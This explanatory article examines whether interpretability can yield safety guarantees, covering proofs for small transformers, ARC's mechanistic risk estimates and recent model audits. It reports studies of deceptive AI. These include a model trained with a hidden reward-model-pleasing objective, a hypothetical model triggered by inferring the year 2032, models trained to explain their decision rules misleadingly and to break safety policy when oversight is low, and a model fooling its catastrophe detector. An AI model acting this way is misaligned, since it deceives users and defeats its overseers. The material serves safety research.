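| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it tries every list | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| The division of the network into separate paths | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also the link between attention and size | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
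| The same, but with the paths' worst cases taken separately | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |
| A simplified version of one path, with a crude limit on the error | 2²¹ to 2²² (2 to 4 million) | 0.0003% |

The proof with 34 million operations relies on the fact that an attention head produces a weighted average of what it copies. Gross and colleagues used this to show that the network must get a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. Each simpler list keeps the largest number and the last one, and fills the other places using at most one other number from the original list. For 5, 30, 60, 12, the simpler lists include 5, 5, 60, 12 and 30, 30, 60, 12. Many lists share the same simpler ones, so the program has far fewer cases to check.

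The 70 percent proof does not need to check every combination of three numbers. The network gives very little attention to a number well below the largest, so the proof can treat every such number as if it pushed the output towards a wrong answer as strongly as the worst of them. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest for this to work, the proof counts the list as a failure, even though the network nearly always gets it right. For the network the researchers studied most closely, this rule alone made about 6.9 percent of all lists count as failures.

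The drop from 70 to 35 percent shows how much a worst-case assumption can weaken a guarantee. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 63. The total is always zero. But a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately uses y = 0 in the first and y = 63 in the second, so it can only guarantee that the total is at least −63. Gross and colleagues reduced such losses by moving the predictable share of one part's variation into the other before taking the worst case. This doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

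The proofs in the last row of the table guarantee a correct answer on about 57 of the 16.8 million lists, even though they take at least as many operations as the 70 percent proof. Reducing the computation for one part of a network doesn't help if the error from that part overwhelms the rest.

For longer lists, trying every case soon becomes impossible. With 20 numbers, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The proof that uses separate paths took under two minutes to guarantee accuracy of at least 88.4 percent. Gross and colleagues estimated the true figure at 99.5 percent from a random sample, which takes little effort and gives a better estimate of average accuracy than the proof does. But a sample can't show that the network is right on lists it doesn't include. The proof divides the possible lists into groups and proves a result for each, so it still gives a guarantee if some lists are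 much more common in use than in testing.

### How small errors compound

According to Gross and colleagues, one main obstacle to shorter proofs is that a network contains many small irregularities that look like random noise. Because nobody can say how these irregularities combine, a proof has to assume the worst case.

In the largest-of-four networks, attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The researchers separated the main patterns in these matrices from the noise. In the network they studied most closely, the noise can change the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. The score itself rises by about 7 when a number increases by one, so the noise has little effect. But the program can establish this only by multiplying the four noise matrices, which is the work a shorter proof is meant to avoid. The cheaper methods give much higher limits:

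| How the program limits the noise | Largest possible effect on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiplies all four matrices and looks at the result | 1.85 |
| Uses the best shortcut the researchers found | 5.67 |
| Finds the most each matrix can stretch a list of numbers, and multiplies these four figures | 43 |
| Adds up the squares of each matrix's entries, takes the square root, and multiplies these four figures | 2,732 |

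With a noise limit of 43, the proof has to allow for noise that makes the network rank a number above one that is six higher. With a limit of 2,732, the noise could outweigh the entire difference between the network's scores for 0 and 63, which is about 440. The guarantee would then be worthless, even though the network is right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

All this happens within a single layer. In a deeper network, each layer takes in the errors of the previous one and adds its own. If the worst-case assumption overstated the error by a factor of only two per layer, the limit would be 4,096 times too high after the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. Real errors mostly cancel because they point in unrelated directions. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If so, better interpretability would not remove the problem, because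 there would be nothing more to understand. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for a calculated estimate instead of a proof.

### Other tasks and larger models

The largest-of-four networks have no MLPs, which are harder to handle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied the MLP in networks that add numbers modulo 59. The earlier account by Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the neurons of such a network and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that their networks' neurons estimate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the area is

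⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where k is one of the network's frequencies. This is the same cosine that picks out the right answer in the network that Nanda and colleagues explained.

From this account, Yip and colleagues proved a limit on the error of the rectangles without running the network on every input. In their main network, the limit was between 48 and 70 percent of the typical area, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3 to 5 percent. The gap exists partly because the rectangles often cover too much in one stretch and too little in a neighbouring one, and the researchers had no efficient way to include this cancellation in the limit. The limit also applies to only one step of the calculation, so it does not guarantee any particular accuracy.

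Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained guarantees of accuracy. Their main networks receive two ways of rearranging five objects and output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe how two research teams had proposed incompatible mechanisms for this kind of task.

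Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure in the weights that both teams had overlooked, and tried to turn all three explanations into proofs. The two older explanations gave no useful guarantee. The proof from the new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks, and ran three times as fast as trying every pair. A proof can therefore help settle which explanation is better, which is useful even where a certifier could check every input. But the new explanation gave weaker results for the other 55 percent of networks, which had learned the same task through the same training.

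Researchers have since proved statements about parts of larger models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved limits on how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders can depart from GPT-2 when the wording of a sentence changes. They enclosed the activations for many synonyms in a continuous region and used a verifier to calculate the largest error anywhere in it. For the autoencoder at layer 1, they typically proved that no activation in the reconstruction is off by more than 1. Changing the wording shifted the model's own activations by a similar amount.

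The results were worse in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors there, so the verifier's caution was not the only reason. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with the verifier in mind reduced the proved limit by about 90 percent. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20 after a change of wording. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which predicts a different next token after 21 percent of single-synonym changes.

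Ladner and Althoff treat each layer separately because their verifiers cannot yet follow a region of inputs through the whole model. This approach doesn't address how errors compound from layer to layer. Other recent work is also local. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes certificates for mechanisms extracted from individual blocks of a transformer, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend findings about attention on one input to a small region around it. These results, like the proofs by Hadad and colleagues that a circuit matches a network, mainly concern whether an explanation is reliable and don't show that the model behaves well. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proofs of accuracy and proofs about circuits are both still limited to small models.

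### Replacing the network with a program

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to run a verified program in place of the network avoids some of these difficulties, because nobody has to prove anything about the noise in the weights. The program doesn't have to match the network exactly, and a replacement can be more accurate. ARC's hand-written version of its 32-weight network made far fewer mistakes than the original.

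Several groups have extracted programs from small networks. Michaud, Tegmark and others (2024), cited by Gross and colleagues, did so automatically for very small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* lists three approaches for transformers. One restricts the transformer's design and training so that it can be converted into a program. Another trains a second network to recover programs from weights, using transformers compiled from known programs. The third rewrites an ordinary trained transformer as a program and uses interventions to find a small part that is enough for the task. This third approach has worked on small transformers trained on algorithms and artificial languages.

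A programmer could write the code for most of these tasks directly. Picking the largest of four numbers, for example, takes one line. Developers use neural networks for tasks such as recognising a runway or answering questions because nobody knows how to write a good program for them. A program extracted from such a network might consist of millions of unexplained numbers with ordinary code around them, and proving it safe would be about as hard as proving the network safe. The plan is most promising when a network has found a short algorithm nobody knew, since people could then use the algorithm without the network.

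### Guarantees for a bounded domain

Supporters of "debuggability", the aim of tracing and correcting faults with predictable results, accept that nobody will prove a large language model harmless on all inputs, because they consider the range of possible inputs too large for any foreseeable method. They want exact guarantees about particular mechanisms on a limited set of inputs, which they call a bounded domain, such as a guarantee that a circuit can't bypass a safeguard unless a certain feature is active. They compare this to a web browser, where engineers can prove that certain routines handle memory safely even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash.

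A guarantee of this kind holds for every input in the domain. If a circuit could bypass the safeguard on one of those inputs, a complete search would find such an input. The guarantee also doesn't depend on finding the only correct explanation, which helps when several circuits fit the same behaviour.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) puts a similar idea into practice. It compares small circuits with short symbolic programs and uses a solver, a program that searches systematically for a counterexample, to check whether the two make the same decisions on every input in a declared domain. Attempts to find suitable circuits in trained models failed, so the paper instead builds circuits that a solver can check. This is encouraging for developers who are willing to change their designs, but it gives less support to the interpretability reply, which is supposed to work on networks that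 are already trained.

The choice of domain also matters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible prompts of five tokens, so even a domain of very short prompts is too large to search one by one. A proof needs some structure that rules out many prompts at once. For the runway detector, engineers could easily define a domain that contains one photograph and every slight variation of its pixels. Defining the set of all images of taxiways, which is what the certifier cares about, would be much harder. Any mathematical definition of that set would probably leave out some real taxiways, and the proof would not apply to them.

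### What would the proof be about?

The theorem about the largest of four numbers is useful because everyone agrees on what the right answer is. The same form of theorem could cover any property that someone can write as a function f, but nobody can yet write "causes no catastrophe" that way. The function would have to take a model's output, such as a piece of software or advice to a government, and calculate whether it leads to disaster. That depends on what people do with the output and how the rest of the world responds.

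Developers could use a stand-in for harm, such as the classifications of a second network trained to recognise dangerous answers. They could then try to prove that the first network rarely produces an answer the second would classify as dangerous. But the theorem would not cover dangerous answers that the second network fails to recognise. Somebody would have to certify that network too, which would again require a definition of harm.

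Researchers could also specify something inside the model, such as Elhage and colleagues' claim that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. This avoids having to define the consequences of an output. But even a correct proof would not help if researchers had mislabelled the feature or the model could deceive people without it.

Even with a perfect definition of harm, the guarantee would have to be far tighter than those researchers have obtained so far. The proof that guarantees 95.3 percent accuracy allows for failures on about 790,000 lists, though the network fails on only about 13,000. If a regulator allowed one catastrophic output in a billion, a proof that overstated the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would be no help. Average accuracy is also the wrong measure when an attacker chooses the inputs, because one failure may be enough to cause harm.

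A smaller gap between the proof and a running network is that the proof uses exact numbers, whereas computers round them. Gross and colleagues leave this for later work and expect that existing methods can handle it. The rounding errors are tiny, but a complete guarantee for a real system would have to cover them, along with the hardware and the software that runs the network.

Sceptics can point out that formal verification takes a lot of work even for ordinary software. Gross and colleagues write that very few large software projects have ever been verified, and none comparable to a large transformer. Supporters of bounded guarantees add that promising a proof of overall safety could create false confidence, because the proof would either cover very little or depend on assumptions that fail in practice.

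Defenders of formal verification, including Dalrymple and colleagues, reply that every safety claim depends on assumptions, and that a proof at least makes them explicit. A certifier can examine a written model of the world and a written definition of unacceptable effects, and engineers can correct either if it turns out to be wrong. Since a simple program can check a proof, a certifier could accept one from an AI system without trusting that system.

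This is a good answer to the charge that proofs are useless unless they are absolute, but it does less to support the interpretability reply. If someone produced an adequate model of the world and a definition of harm, a certifier could use them to check a system's actions directly, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, without a proof about its weights. Until then, explanations can yield proofs only about properties that people can already define, and nobody has a definition that a proof could use for the dangers that most worry Russell and others.

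## Could a calculated estimate take the place of a proof?

A proof has to assume the worst about whatever it leaves unexplained, which weakens the guarantee. ARC proposes to give up the guarantee and calculate a mechanistic estimate instead. This is a figure for a network's behaviour, such as a failure rate, deduced from the network's weights rather than measured by running the network. The calculation treats a network's irregularities as unrelated unless someone has found a connection between them, so new information can overturn the estimate.

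### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the assumption behind such estimates. If nobody knows of a relationship between two quantities X and Y, the default guess for the average of their product is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Mathematicians already reason this way about questions they cannot settle. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes x and x + 2. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, which grows without limit. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime as a random number. This and the other known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 percent.

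The same reasoning fails for pairs x and x + 1. It gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many prime pairs of this kind, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues point out that the calculated probability accounts for chance but not for the possibility of an overlooked connection.

They would like a program, called a "heuristic estimator", that does for such arguments what a proof checker does for proofs. A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, whereas a heuristic estimator would always give a best guess based on the arguments it has received so far. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have, such as accepting whatever has a proof and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but they knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*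 (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

### From one layer to the next

A network with two neurons shows how such an estimate works. Its single input x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neurons compute

a = ReLU(x)  b = ReLU(−x)

Suppose a network's output is a − b, where a and b are neurons, and anything above 3 counts as a failure. A researcher can estimate the failure rate without running the network by calculating each neuron's mean, 0.40, and variance, 0.34. If the neurons are independent, a − b has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68. A normal distribution with these values exceeds 3 about once in 7,200 cases, which is the estimated failure rate.

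But the neurons are not independent. One is always zero when the other is active, so their product ab is always zero. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which here is 0 − 0.40² = −0.16. Including it raises the variance of a − b to 0.68 + 2 × 0.16 = 1 and the failure rate to 1 in 740. This is exactly right, because a − b equals x.

The correction doesn't always help. If a failure means that a + b exceeds 3, the estimate gets much worse:

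| Failure | Estimate assuming independence | Estimate with the covariance | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a − b > 3 | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 740 |
| a + b > 3 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 370 |

The sum a + b is the absolute value of x, and it takes high values more often than a normal variable with the same mean and variance. The first estimate left out both this and the covariance, and the two errors happened to cancel. Christiano and colleagues expect such cases, and do not require every valid new argument to bring an estimate closer to the truth.

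Researchers can describe the shape of a distribution more fully with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. In cumulant propagation, researchers start with the cumulants of the input, calculate each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, and drop any above a chosen order to keep the calculation manageable.

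### Three conditions, each one in a million

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how much computation an explanation could save. Suppose a detector marks a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions are all true. Each is true for one input in a million, and someone who understands the model knows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

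10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring this by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately would take at least about 3 million. Each condition would occur only once on average in a million runs, so a reliable measurement would need more, but even 300 million runs would be a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

Without knowing how the conditions are related, a proof could guarantee only that they coincide at most once in a million inputs, because they cannot all be true more often than any one of them is. The estimate is a trillion times lower solely because it treats the conditions as independent. If a common cause made all three true for one input in a billion, the real rate would be a billion times the estimate, and 3 million runs would almost certainly not reveal it. Testing could not establish independence here, just as it could not for Butler and Finelli's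 separately written programs, so ARC hopes to deduce it from the model's structure.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's researchers judge their methods by whether they can do at least as well as random sampling. They conjecture that this is always possible, given the right explanation, and call the conjecture the matching sampling principle. It uses these symbols:

- θ is the network's weights.
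- x is a random input, and c is a context that poses a particular question about the network.
- m(c) and v(c) are the mean and variance of the network's output over all inputs x in context c.
- π is an explanation of the weights, whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ.
- ε is the tolerance, which sets how precise the answer must be.
- G is the estimator, a program that calculates an estimate of m(c) from θ, π, c and ε.

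According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimator G, and every set of weights θ has an explanation π, such that for any ε

E[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − m(c))²] ≤ ε² E[v(c)]

where E is the average over random contexts. The left side is the estimator's average squared error. The right side is the error that would result from running the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the outputs, and the estimator may take only about as long as those runs would. With ε = 0.01, for example, it competes with 10,000 samples. The contexts are there to prevent cheating. If there were only one question, π could simply contain the answer.

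The estimator must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this, but loosely it means that the program deduces its answer from the network's structure and doesn't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, and the explanation suggests an average output of 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator has to answer 100 ÷ 2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because nothing it has deduced from the network's structure implies that the other million or so inputs also give 1.

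ARC argues that any pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause that can be explained. For example, the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) is true for one in eight random inputs. Multiplying the probabilities of its two halves gives one in sixteen, because it counts x₂ twice. Given an explanation that x₂ appears in both halves, the estimator can correct the error without running the circuit. If an estimator can match sampling in every case, ARC expects it to do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

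An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version of the principle. For every training program T, which turns a random seed s into weights θ, there should be an explaining program that turns the same seed into an explanation π in a similar amount of time. The explaining program would follow the training and extend the explanation as each new piece of structure appeared. If explaining took exactly as long as training, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

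### Success with random networks

In May 2026 ARC published evidence that a mechanistic method can outperform sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of multilayer perceptrons over normally distributed inputs. The perceptrons have random weights, as networks do before training.

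Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of neurons per layer. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so their method is always faster on a sufficiently wide network. The proof assumes fairly high precision and polynomial activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU, but they believe they could extend it.

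Their experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer and the same amount of computation, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower for four. With eight, the method was less accurate than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that with four hidden layers the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did, but often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code.

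The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues changed the network so that its final neurons gave 1 if their input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, then estimated how often each gave 1. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. Their method had a typical error of less than 30 percent for events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000. By the 3/n rule, 5,695 samples without a failure would show only that the rate was probably below one in 1,900.

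Developers could also use such estimates in training. If a rare but disastrous event never occurs during ordinary training, the network doesn't learn to avoid it. If developers adjusted the weights to lower a mechanistic estimate of the expected harm, the network could learn to avoid an event that had never happened. As a first test, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues trained a small random network in this way to imitate a larger one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

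The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* has since described similar methods for other random problems. It reports that they roughly match sampling at estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has, but are still worse than sampling at estimating the permanent of a random matrix, a sum of products of its entries.

### Rare outputs of small language models

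Estimating the probability of a catastrophe could reveal a risk even when testers can't find an input that causes one. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers would have to write 2032 news articles realistic enough to trigger the bad behavior, and a capable model might detect inconsistencies in them. With a good estimator, they could instead randomize details such as the president's name, so that a tiny share of the articles would be convincing. The estimator might identify three neurons that each check one detail and calculate how often all three would be active together, even if nobody found an article that activated all three.

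Hilton and Gabriel Wu had earlier tested several estimators on small language models with one to four layers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). In place of a catastrophe, they used a harmless event, in which the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token, such as "tree". They chose tokens for which this had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

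Their best method based on the model's internals split the final activations for each sample into two parts and treated them as independent. It could then combine every first part with every second part, so 100,000 samples gave ten billion artificial cases. They compared this method with importance sampling, in which researchers choose inputs that make the event more likely and then correct for that choice. In one model, the average error score over eight kinds of text was 6.5 for a constant guess, 3.8 for the method based on internals, and 3.3 and 2.2 for two versions of importance sampling.

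Looking inside the model therefore helped, but less than choosing better inputs. This was a limited test of mechanistic methods, because the method used only final-layer activations and ignored how the model had produced them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with another method that uses final-layer activations.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

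In June 2026 ARC invited others to improve on its results, offering at least $100,000 in prizes for programs that estimate the average outputs of random networks from their weights (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd, which runs the contest, limits computation but allows any method, including sampling.

The networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons, far deeper than those on which ARC's method had done well. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The organisers therefore made the second-phase networks wider and shallower (16 layers of 1,024 neurons) to give cumulant propagation a better chance. Entries close on 17 October 2026, so the contest has no final result yet.

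Contestants have published many of their methods. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), the contestant skye_nygaard replaced random inputs with a fixed set spread very evenly in all directions, and reported a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling's. The inputs were the same for every network, so choosing them required no knowledge of the weights.

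*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial survey of the entries, describes a mechanistic estimator that cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77 percent and beat ARC's fourth-order method with about a two-hundredth of the computation. Its error was still about eight times the error from using the well-chosen inputs. Combining the two approaches may work better than either alone. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an early entry in the second phase, weights propagation at three quarters and sampling at one quarter, and reports a 25 percent improvement on its baseline.

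The contest's first phase shows that sampling is harder to beat in deep networks than ARC's results for four-layer networks might suggest. But contestants had to estimate averages, which is what sampling does best. The contest does not test whether mechanistic methods keep their advantage for rare events, where even well-chosen inputs may never trigger the failure.

### Trained networks and the catastrophe detector

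Calculated estimates have so far clearly beaten sampling only on untrained networks, which do nothing useful. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimator after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the higher-order cumulants are small enough to drop. Training can make a few of them very important, much as the shape of the distribution mattered for a + b. ARC suspects that an explanation could show which ones the estimator should keep. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained, but it had not solved even that case.

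Another obstacle is that current methods need a formula for the distribution of inputs, and none exists for the requests that people send to a language model. ARC suggests using a second network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs and treating the two as one large network. The estimate would then depend on how realistic those inputs were. Even a correct failure rate for ordinary requests would not apply to an attacker's requests, so ARC would also search for distributions that make failures more likely. An audience member objected that real threats would involve long interactions. Hilton agreed that the method would have to cover repeated runs of a model and any programs it called, which he said sounds "scarily ambitious".

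Someone also has to define a catastrophe. As with a proof, a second network could serve as the definition. ARC suggests a detector made of several language models that investigate each output, but a model cleverer than its detector could learn to deceive it. ARC plans to address this by explaining why the detector normally finds nothing wrong, and raising an alarm whenever the detector finds nothing wrong for some other reason. This would require explaining both the model and the detector.

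### A number without an explanation that people can read

ARC does not expect people to understand π. It could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because it only has to let a program calculate accurate estimates. ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers seek. Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for π.

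An accurate estimator would provide the number for remaining risk that other interpretability methods have failed to supply. It could also meet some of a certifier's other requirements without a readable explanation. Engineers could give the estimator a distribution of desert images to find out how the runway detector would perform in the desert. After retraining the detector, they could update the explanation and calculate the failure rate again. However, they would still need to think of testing desert conditions, and a failure rate would not tell them which part of the network to repair. If certification requires people to know why a system fails, an estimate would not be enough.

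Even if a calculated estimate is enough, the certifier still has to know whether to trust it. Unlike a proof checker, ARC's estimator need not be able to check the explanation it receives. A training program might try many sets of weights and keep one that fails unusually often by chance. The explaining program could record this but could not prove it briefly, so the estimator would have to accept the record without checking it. ARC says that a version with checkable explanations would take longer by a factor equal to the number of weights, and doubts that this would be feasible. An outside certifier would therefore need access to the training process or confidence in the people who ran it.

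The estimate also leaves out the risk that it is wrong, as the pairs x and x + 1 show. Suppose an estimator puts a model's failure rate at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it has missed a connection and the real rate is one in 1,000. The certifier should then put the risk at about one in a million, and lowering the estimate further would barely change that figure. By the 3/n rule, to show that such mistakes affect fewer than one model in 1,000, the certifier would have to check the estimator on about 3,000 models with known failure rates and find no such mistake. That may be practical for small networks that a program can generate and test automatically. For advanced models, the certifier would have to assume that the estimator's record on small networks carries over.

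## What has interpretability contributed to safety decisions about real models?

Developers decide every few months whether to release a new model, and they publish some of their reasons. Researchers have also tested whether looking inside a model helps people find flaws or predict its behaviour. The published reasons and the test results are both evidence about whether an explanation of how a network works can support a safety claim.

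### A blind audit

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They had trained a language model to give the answers it predicted reward models would score highly, even when those answers were worse for the user. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it.

The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also tested the model's behaviour and searched its training data.

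This comparison doesn't show how much the weights helped, because the three teams that had them also had the data. In a later online exchange, Marks said that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, had been a good alternative to autoencoders in the audit. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, so interpretability is less necessary for such tasks.

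The training data included documents describing the supposed biases of reward models, which a search could find. A flaw that nobody planted might leave no such trace. All four teams also studied the same flaw in the same model, so the audit provides very little evidence about how often a team would miss other kinds of flaws.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Also in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting requests with harmful intent. They compared an ordinary probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion weights, with a probe that could use only one or a few features from an autoencoder.

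Smith and colleagues trained the detectors on 4,046 requests. Some had jailbreaks added to disguise the harm, and others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The hardest test used 3,850 requests from different collections, with two jailbreaks and two innocent instructions that the detectors had not seen in training. They expected the autoencoder to do better here because a detector that uses only a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

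Instead, the ordinary probe did better on unfamiliar requests than the detectors built from autoencoder features. Each detector's score was the probability that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector with a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One with about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

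The autoencoder caused part of the problem by discarding relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A score of 0.95 instead of 0.999 means ranking one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. A certifier who checked the reconstruction only on familiar requests would have missed most of this loss.

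The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison. Removing them probably helped the ordinary probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders.

Other tests have mostly had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoder probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. Simpler methods could also find accidental patterns in the data. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which autoencoders had a slight advantage at detecting biological misuse, and another in which ordinary probes were better at detecting deception.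 Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, argues that most tests have used clean labels and test data much like the training data, and may therefore underestimate how well autoencoders work in real use. DeepMind's test did use unfamiliar data, so this objection only partly applies to it.

Marks disputed what DeepMind's result shows about autoencoders. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a detector limited to a few of those concepts might still not work better in new conditions. He also thinks that a probe used only as a classifier, like the one that performed best in the test, should not count as interpretability.

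Marks sees more promise in cases where developers know what is wrong but have no data that isolates it. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. He and his colleagues removed this reliance by finding and switching off the features for gender, without any examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he expected, but still thinks interpretability could solve problems of this type when almost nothing else can.

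### What internal methods add to questioning

An auditor who looks inside a model can also talk to it, so some of what internal methods seem to reveal might have come out in conversation. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources of information in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each case had ten fields, and each rule used one to four of them. In one scenario, a model might agree to violate a safety policy only if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

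A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, another third learned to give a confident explanation that named entirely different fields, and the rest received no training in explanation. For each model, an AI agent saw the model's decisions in ten cases, formed a theory of the rule, and used it to predict the decisions in 90 others. Some agents also received the model's explanations or the output of one internal method.

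The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The margins of error are about two points either way.

| What the agent had besides ten decisions | Model gives no trained explanation | Model explains truthfully | Model explains misleadingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
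| Autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model answered truthfully, asking it was the best method. When its answers were untruthful, gradients and relevance patching improved predictions by roughly three to five points. Gradients measure how much a small change in each field's representation would affect the decision, and relevance patching refines the same idea. Autoencoder features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

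Zhong and colleagues express the underlying problem as a limit on what an internal method can add:

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here I is the information the method's output provides about the model's decision, beyond what the auditor can learn from the ten decisions, the model's explanation and the new case. If a truthful explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is zero for any internal method. Researchers who never ask the model for an explanation can therefore credit an internal method with information they could have got by asking.

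To find out why most methods failed, the researchers measured what influenced each method's scores. Relevance patching scores depended mostly on whether a field was part of the hidden rule, which explained 56 percent of their variation in one scenario. For one method that reads the model's intermediate activations, that factor explained about 2 percent of the variation, while the field's identity explained 47 percent. Such a method can show that a model represents the level of oversight, but not whether the model bases its decision on that level. Scores from autoencoder features identified the fields in the rule no better than chance.

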